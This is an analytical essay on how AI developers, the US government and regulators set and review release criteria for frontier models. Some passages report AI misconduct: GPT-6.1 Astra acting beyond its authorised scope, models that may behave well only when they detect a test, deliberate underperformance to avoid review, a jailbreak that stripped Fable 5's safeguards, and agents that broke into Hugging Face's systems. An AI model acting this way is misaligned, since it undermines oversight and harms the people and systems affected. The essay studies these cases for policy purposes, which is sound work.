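A Critical rating has since worked more like a condition on release than a ban. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a second model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted security firms and researchers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. This ability is valuable to people who repair software, and OpenAI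 passed the critical findings to Linux's maintainers. Criminals could use the same ability to attack systems, and a threshold based only on capability could not distinguish between the two uses.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. For instance, an agent told to repair one program might also alter another. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back models "like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

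It is doubtful whether OpenAI was applying criteria it had published. The capability thresholds can't explain the decision by themselves, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the highest one and was on sale. The relevant question was whether the model followed its instructions. OpenAI's published 2025 framework listed reliable obedience to instructions among the things a developer might show to prove that a capable model was safe, but gave no figure for how often a model could exceed its instructions and still pass. OpenAI may have had a figure internally, or its staff may have found the results alarming.

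In this case the lack of a threshold probably did little harm. The company gave up revenue, so there is little reason to suspect that it bent its criteria in its own favour, and it could reverse the decision later. The lack of a threshold will be more worrying when a company decides to release a model and stands to gain revenue. A headline on Techkoll, whose articles are machine-written, gave 17 November as the launch date of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is correct, customers would want to know how often each version exceeded its instructions, and what rate OpenAI would have considered too high for release.

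#### Models at work before release

A decision about release also comes late, because the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. METR attributed much of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI models that the company had built over the previous six months and never released. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable of these models estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. A model that doesn't follow its instructions could do damage inside the company or influence how its successor is trained.

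OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and keeps its frontier models off the live internet. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones, so the public may learn of such a model only after it is in use.

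### From thresholds to arguments

Both companies have been moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have required them for decades from the operators of nuclear plants and, since the fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, from the offshore industry. The operator has to explain why its system is safe enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation rather than setting a threshold for the operator to meet.

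Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. One is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret. Another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe and general fault in their goals that nobody knows about. Four further claims support that one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, the way the current models were trained, and direct tests of their behaviour. Because the claims are separate, a reader who rejects one can say exactly where the argument fails.

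Safety cases suit a new technology partly because a threshold covers only the dangers people thought of when they set it, whereas a developer making a safety case has to defend the claim that nobody has overlooked anything (claim seven in Anthropic's report). Safety cases also let developers change their evidence as models change. OpenAI, for example, measures whether a model reveals its intentions in the reasoning it writes out before answering. Monitors can more easily catch a model that plans to cheat if it writes down the plan. Nobody could have written a test for this in 2020, when models did not reason in this way.

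Members of a review body who ask for safety cases still have to agree on several things, including how probable safety must be. "Very unlikely" might mean one chance in 20 or one in a million. If the harm is a thousand times as large as the benefit, only a chance of harm below about one in a thousand is acceptable. Members who use safety cases set a threshold for how probable safety must be instead of for what a model can do, and that threshold is easier to leave vague.

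They must also agree on how to combine evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a hidden fault, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees three test results, each three times as likely from a sound model as from a faulty one. If the results are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 108, a probability of just under 1%. But if the model behaves well in all three tests for the same reason, that it recognises when it is being tested, the results count as only one. The odds are then 1 to 12, a probability of nearly 8%. Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the limitations of its report. Two honest reviewers could therefore see the same evidence and reach probabilities that differ about eightfold, because only one of them thinks the tests are independent.

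Finally, someone must be free to reject the safety case. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that they had missed the danger because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. AI developers write their own safety cases, and their executives decide whether to accept them. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

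### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have reached 52% by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. Nearly all the frameworks failed to state a numerical limit on acceptable risk or the level of capability at which the company would pause development. Anthropic and OpenAI have found these thresholds the hardest to set.

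A low score may reflect a poor framework or an unsuitable comparison. Aviation regulators can set a tolerable crash rate because they have records of millions of flights, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. A developer that made up a tolerable rate would have scored higher without becoming safer. Still, several of the missing items, such as a procedure for finding risks nobody has listed, don't require statistics.

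The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies' conduct as well as their documents. In its December 2025 index, no company scored above C+ overall, and none scored above D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The institute also campaigns, and on 18 November 2026 it published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself. A company with a poor grade will therefore question the institute's impartiality. Critics would need to show which grades were wrong, and they can do so because the institute publishes its criteria.

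Both exercises mostly assess companies' written policies, and a framework can score well even if executives ignore it. Anthropic's 2023 policy was more definite than its current one and would probably have scored higher on pausing, but the company withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. California and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks, which makes it harder to abandon one quietly, but developers still choose most of what goes into them.

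## Government and outside review of frontier AI models

A company that writes its own release criteria can also change them, which is one reason people want governments and outside experts to review frontier models too. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to their major new models for testing before and after release. The testers now work for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

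CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the spring of 2026, as California Insider reported. Almost a month earlier, Anthropic had described a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, without specific training, so other companies' models were likely to acquire it too.

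### Who sets the test and who applies it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had asked for access to models 90 days before release, but Trump walked away from it in May, and the final order asks for up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order's text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a review in four steps:

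1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) devise a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
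4. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The review is voluntary, so a developer can refuse to take part. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement or give anyone a right they could enforce in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no appeal under the order.

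The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold, however carefully the NSA applied it. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that an intelligence agency makes the final determination, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for a model that can find unknown flaws.

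### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to restrict a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic it needed a licence to share either model with any foreign national, anywhere. His letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

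The government acted because a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other publicly available models had similar ones. Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

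Anthropic's argument relied on the principle that like cases should be treated alike. If a jailbreak justified suspending Fable, it should have justified suspending the other models too. The government could reasonably have answered that the cases differed, because bypassing Fable's safeguards gave access to much stronger hacking abilities. But officials published no criterion, so outsiders could not tell whether they had relied on this distinction.

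On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some sources count 18 days, ending when the controls were lifted, and others count 19, ending when customers regained access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives both end dates. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Neither side explained what technical changes had secured the approval, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

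The decision is almost useless as a precedent because the government gave no reason that another developer could apply to its own model. A company that later discovers a jailbreak can't tell from Fable's case how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts, or what fix would be enough.

In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It did not object to government review itself. When Fable returned, Anthropic joined Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others in proposing an industry-wide scale for scoring the severity of jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*. Officials and developers could have used such a scale on 12 June, at least to identify what they disagreed about.

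#### A request OpenAI did not refuse

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him as writing, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

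The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, according to the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. The executive order allows up to 30 days of government access, but she notes that the case left unclear when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension and what happens when they end. She also questions how voluntary the process was, since developers probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying, and OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market.

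### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to agree on a framework for the voluntary reviews. They met the deadline but did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order requires the cyber test to be classified and that officials also treat the threshold as classified, but that the order does not classify the framework itself. A White House official said that although the framework was unclassified, the administration would not necessarily broadcast it to everyone.

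Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials showed the final version to invited companies, and people briefed on the meetings described it to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). It covers models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning that the developer does not release the weights. During the review the developer stores the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Several officials review the model together, and they prefer one that is nearly ready for release to an early version.

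The companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have to work partly from memory. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that one source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The report also found no process for telling the public about incidents, although agents run by OpenAI had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

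The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible technologies would suggest the opposite. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, as the Fable suspension showed, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Officials can do little about an open model after its release, which explains the exclusion but is also a reason to review the model beforehand.

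"State-of-the-art" is also an odd criterion for danger, because a model that leads the field this year may be ordinary next year but still just as able to break into a hospital's computers. If the framework requires both leading capabilities and a national security risk, a smaller company could later release an equally dangerous model without review.

### Missing criteria and secret criteria

Critics usually complain that the criteria are secret, but some of them may not exist.

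| | Does it exist? | Who knows what it is? |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber test and its threshold | Probably, since the order required them by 1 August | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" |
| Definitions of "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" | Apparently not in any clear form | Even companies briefed on the framework are unsure |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Unclear | Nobody has published any |
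| The reason for lifting the controls on Fable | Presumably | Officials and perhaps Anthropic |

Publishing the framework won't supply a missing criterion. Without one, officials have to decide what "national security risk" means after a model arrives, when they already know which company made it and how that company gets on with the administration. Students in Uhlmann and Cohen's study bent their criteria in this position. Different officials may also mean different things by "national security risk". Only a written definition, even a provisional one, can solve these problems.

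Officials who use a secret criterion may apply it consistently and reach correct verdicts, but the secrecy harms everyone else. A developer can't design a model to stay below a threshold it has never seen, and a hospital that buys an approved model doesn't know what the approval means. Nobody outside the review body can spot a mistake in the test. Officials could remedy much of this by publishing the criterion.

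When officials keep their criterion secret, people outside the process see only a verdict without an explanation. They would see the same thing if officials had no criterion, so they can't tell whether one exists.

### The case against secrecy, and the replies

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects that developers get no notice of what would trigger it. Fuller would have shared this complaint. She points out that the United States has long published the thresholds for its export controls, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping assessment methods classified. Companies could use the published thresholds to work out their obligations.

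The obvious numerical criterion for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a draft American bill would set one of 10²⁶. Developers know this figure before training starts, and it is hard to dispute. But De Mooy warns that it measures risk poorly, because a developer can stay just under the threshold, find a more efficient method, or add dangerous abilities after training with little further computation. She would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine, and then test what those models can do.

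She also wants every review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as approval or a limited release, with written reasons and a right to appeal to another authority. If the review ran out of time, the developer could release the model unless the government used a specific legal power to stop it. That default would be reckless for a virus, but it is easier to defend for closed models, which the developer can withdraw after release. The present process provides neither reasons nor an appeal, so it fails two of the conditions that Norman Daniels and James Sabin set for a fair process.

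Secrecy also favours large firms. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models were included, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that open-source developers were largely left out. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had already pointed out that a small company that wasn't briefed has to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing what it involves. Excluding open models spares their developers the review but gives them no say in rules that may later become compulsory.

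The choice of trusted partners could matter even more, because a security firm with early access to the best model has an advantage over a rival without it. De Mooy says about 100 organisations have been approved. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* warns that people may attribute approvals to cronyism and refusals to politics. Even if these suspicions are wrong, officials can't show that without giving reasons for their decisions.

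The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch an error. This slightly overstates the director's role, since the order also gives the Treasury and CISA a part in designing the test. But the director makes the final decision, and most outside experts can't check it because the test is classified. The federation proposes that research centres such as MITRE, which already work for the Defense Department in secure buildings, assess the government's evaluation standards. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work they do. The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because their money comes from the department to which the NSA belongs and not from AI developers.

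#### What secrecy protects

Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions. A developer that knew them could train its model to do well on those questions but not on others, or to do badly on purpose to avoid a review. An attacker could learn which techniques the government isn't looking for. Even critics of the framework mostly concede this. But that reason doesn't justify hiding as much as the administration has. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the standards a model must meet.

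A Semafor columnist offers a different defence, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He argues that nobody knows exactly how large language models work or how to certify one as safe, so the government has no settled method to reveal. He compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, which took decades of science and regulation to become safe. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new abilities to attack and defend computers, which it would want to keep private anyway.

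The columnist is probably right about the science, and Louis Kaplow's argument supports starting with an open standard when officials have seen few cases. Immature science is a reason not to fix a permanent threshold, but officials can still publish a provisional one, along with their reasons for each decision. Aviation became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes, so every manufacturer could avoid the same faults. A framework without public incident reports gives up much of that benefit. The columnist also acknowledges critics who fear that people could lose control of AI altogether and think it is the first technology too dangerous to learn about through accidents.

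### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the August framework, the one-page accord is public. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, but it has no legal force. The accord used the term "super intelligence" in its title before the government had defined it. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a definition.

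Each company commits to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without permission;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

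The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares outside review of AI companies to that of banks and public companies, where managers are not the only ones who judge whether their controls work. It also notes that the accord names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test. The companies promise to meet regularly and develop standards later. A review body that knows its criteria are incomplete can reasonably agree on a procedure first, but under this accord the firms being reviewed will also write the standards.

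Officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to Reuters. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. It is also to announce by then how it will implement the controls, including those meant to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, so a committee could meet before the standards are finished.

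#### What an auditor can check without a standard

An auditor who starts on 31 December may have no minimum standard for her first month, but she can still do useful work. She can check that the internal team exists, that its members can reach the executives, and that engineers fixed the faults the team reported. She can also compare what the company does with what it promised in its own frontier safety framework.

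She can also measure how well a control works. Suppose a company has a program that should raise an alarm whenever one of its AI agents enters a system without permission. The auditor plants 59 intrusions, and the program catches them all. If it missed 5% of such intrusions, the chance of catching all 59 would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

She can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5% of intrusions like the ones she planted. To say with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, she would need to plant 299 intrusions and find that it missed none.

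She can't say, however, whether the program is good enough. Missing one intrusion in 20 might be tolerable if a second safeguard catches most of the rest, and disastrous if nothing does. Without a threshold, she doesn't know whether to plant 59 intrusions or 299. And if the company sets the threshold after seeing her results, it can choose one that its program has already passed. She could guard against this by asking the company to commit to a threshold before she begins.

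Financial auditors avoid part of this problem because an independent board writes the accounting standards they check against, but they have still had trouble staying independent of the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning even more from it as a consultant, and failed to stop the fraud that destroyed both firms. In 2002 Congress created a separate board to set rules for auditors of public companies and inspect their work. The accord has no such board, so a company can choose its auditor, pay it and replace it if it is too strict.

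### Evaluators who work by agreement

Some developers were using outside evaluators before the accord, including OpenAI, which described its arrangements in November 2025. It asks some groups to test models for dangerous abilities and others to review its own methods, and it invites experts in fields such as biology to try the models directly. METR and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their users, have tested OpenAI's models before release. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators regardless of the result. The evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI checks their work for confidential information and factual errors before they publish it.

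These agreements give outsiders access they could not get otherwise, but the company sets the terms. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to approve the report. None of the other reports on METR's website had needed such approval. The condition may have been reasonable, since METR had received sensitive information. Disclosing the condition let readers judge it, but they can't know what an evaluator would have written without it.

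Miles Brundage, who once advised OpenAI on policy, founded an institute to promote independent audits and published a proposal for auditing standards with many co-authors in January 2026. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, ranging from audits with limited time and limited access to a company's systems to checks thorough enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty. The levels would stop companies from presenting a brief inspection as a full audit. But they only measure how much confidence an audit deserves, so someone else must still decide how safe the model has to be.

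### Laws that ask for criteria in writing

The European Union has gone further by asking developers to define in advance how much risk they will accept. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners.

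The code sets the main criteria but leaves each developer to write its own thresholds. A developer that signs the safety chapter must assess at least four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do, which tests must be able to measure, and explains which tiers it would accept and why. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before releasing the model.

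At least one tier has to be higher than any the model has reached. A developer whose model has passed its highest threshold, as GPT-6 Astra did in cybersecurity, would have to add a higher one or justify a different kind of criterion. The code also calls for a safety margin, although Anthropic has already dropped its own, which it judged unmeasurable.

The Commission's AI Office receives the frameworks and a report on each model, so a developer has to defend its thresholds to a body that can reject them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

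California leaves more of the criteria to the developer. Its law took effect in January 2026 and covers companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. The company writes the criteria, and the state can fine it up to $1 million if it breaks them. The company must also publicly justify any material change to the framework.

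But the law also gives a company a reason to promise less. A company that pledges to stop at a fixed level of hacking ability can be fined for breaking that pledge, while a pledge to "consider appropriate measures" carries little risk of a fine. The reporting rules also have gaps. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. According to Axios, state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

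Illinois has also adopted a law that requires written criteria. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law, so the developer writes the criteria there too. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, with the usual drawbacks of an open standard, but someone other than the developer would have made the final judgement. Lawmakers removed the prohibition when they brought the act into line with California's law.
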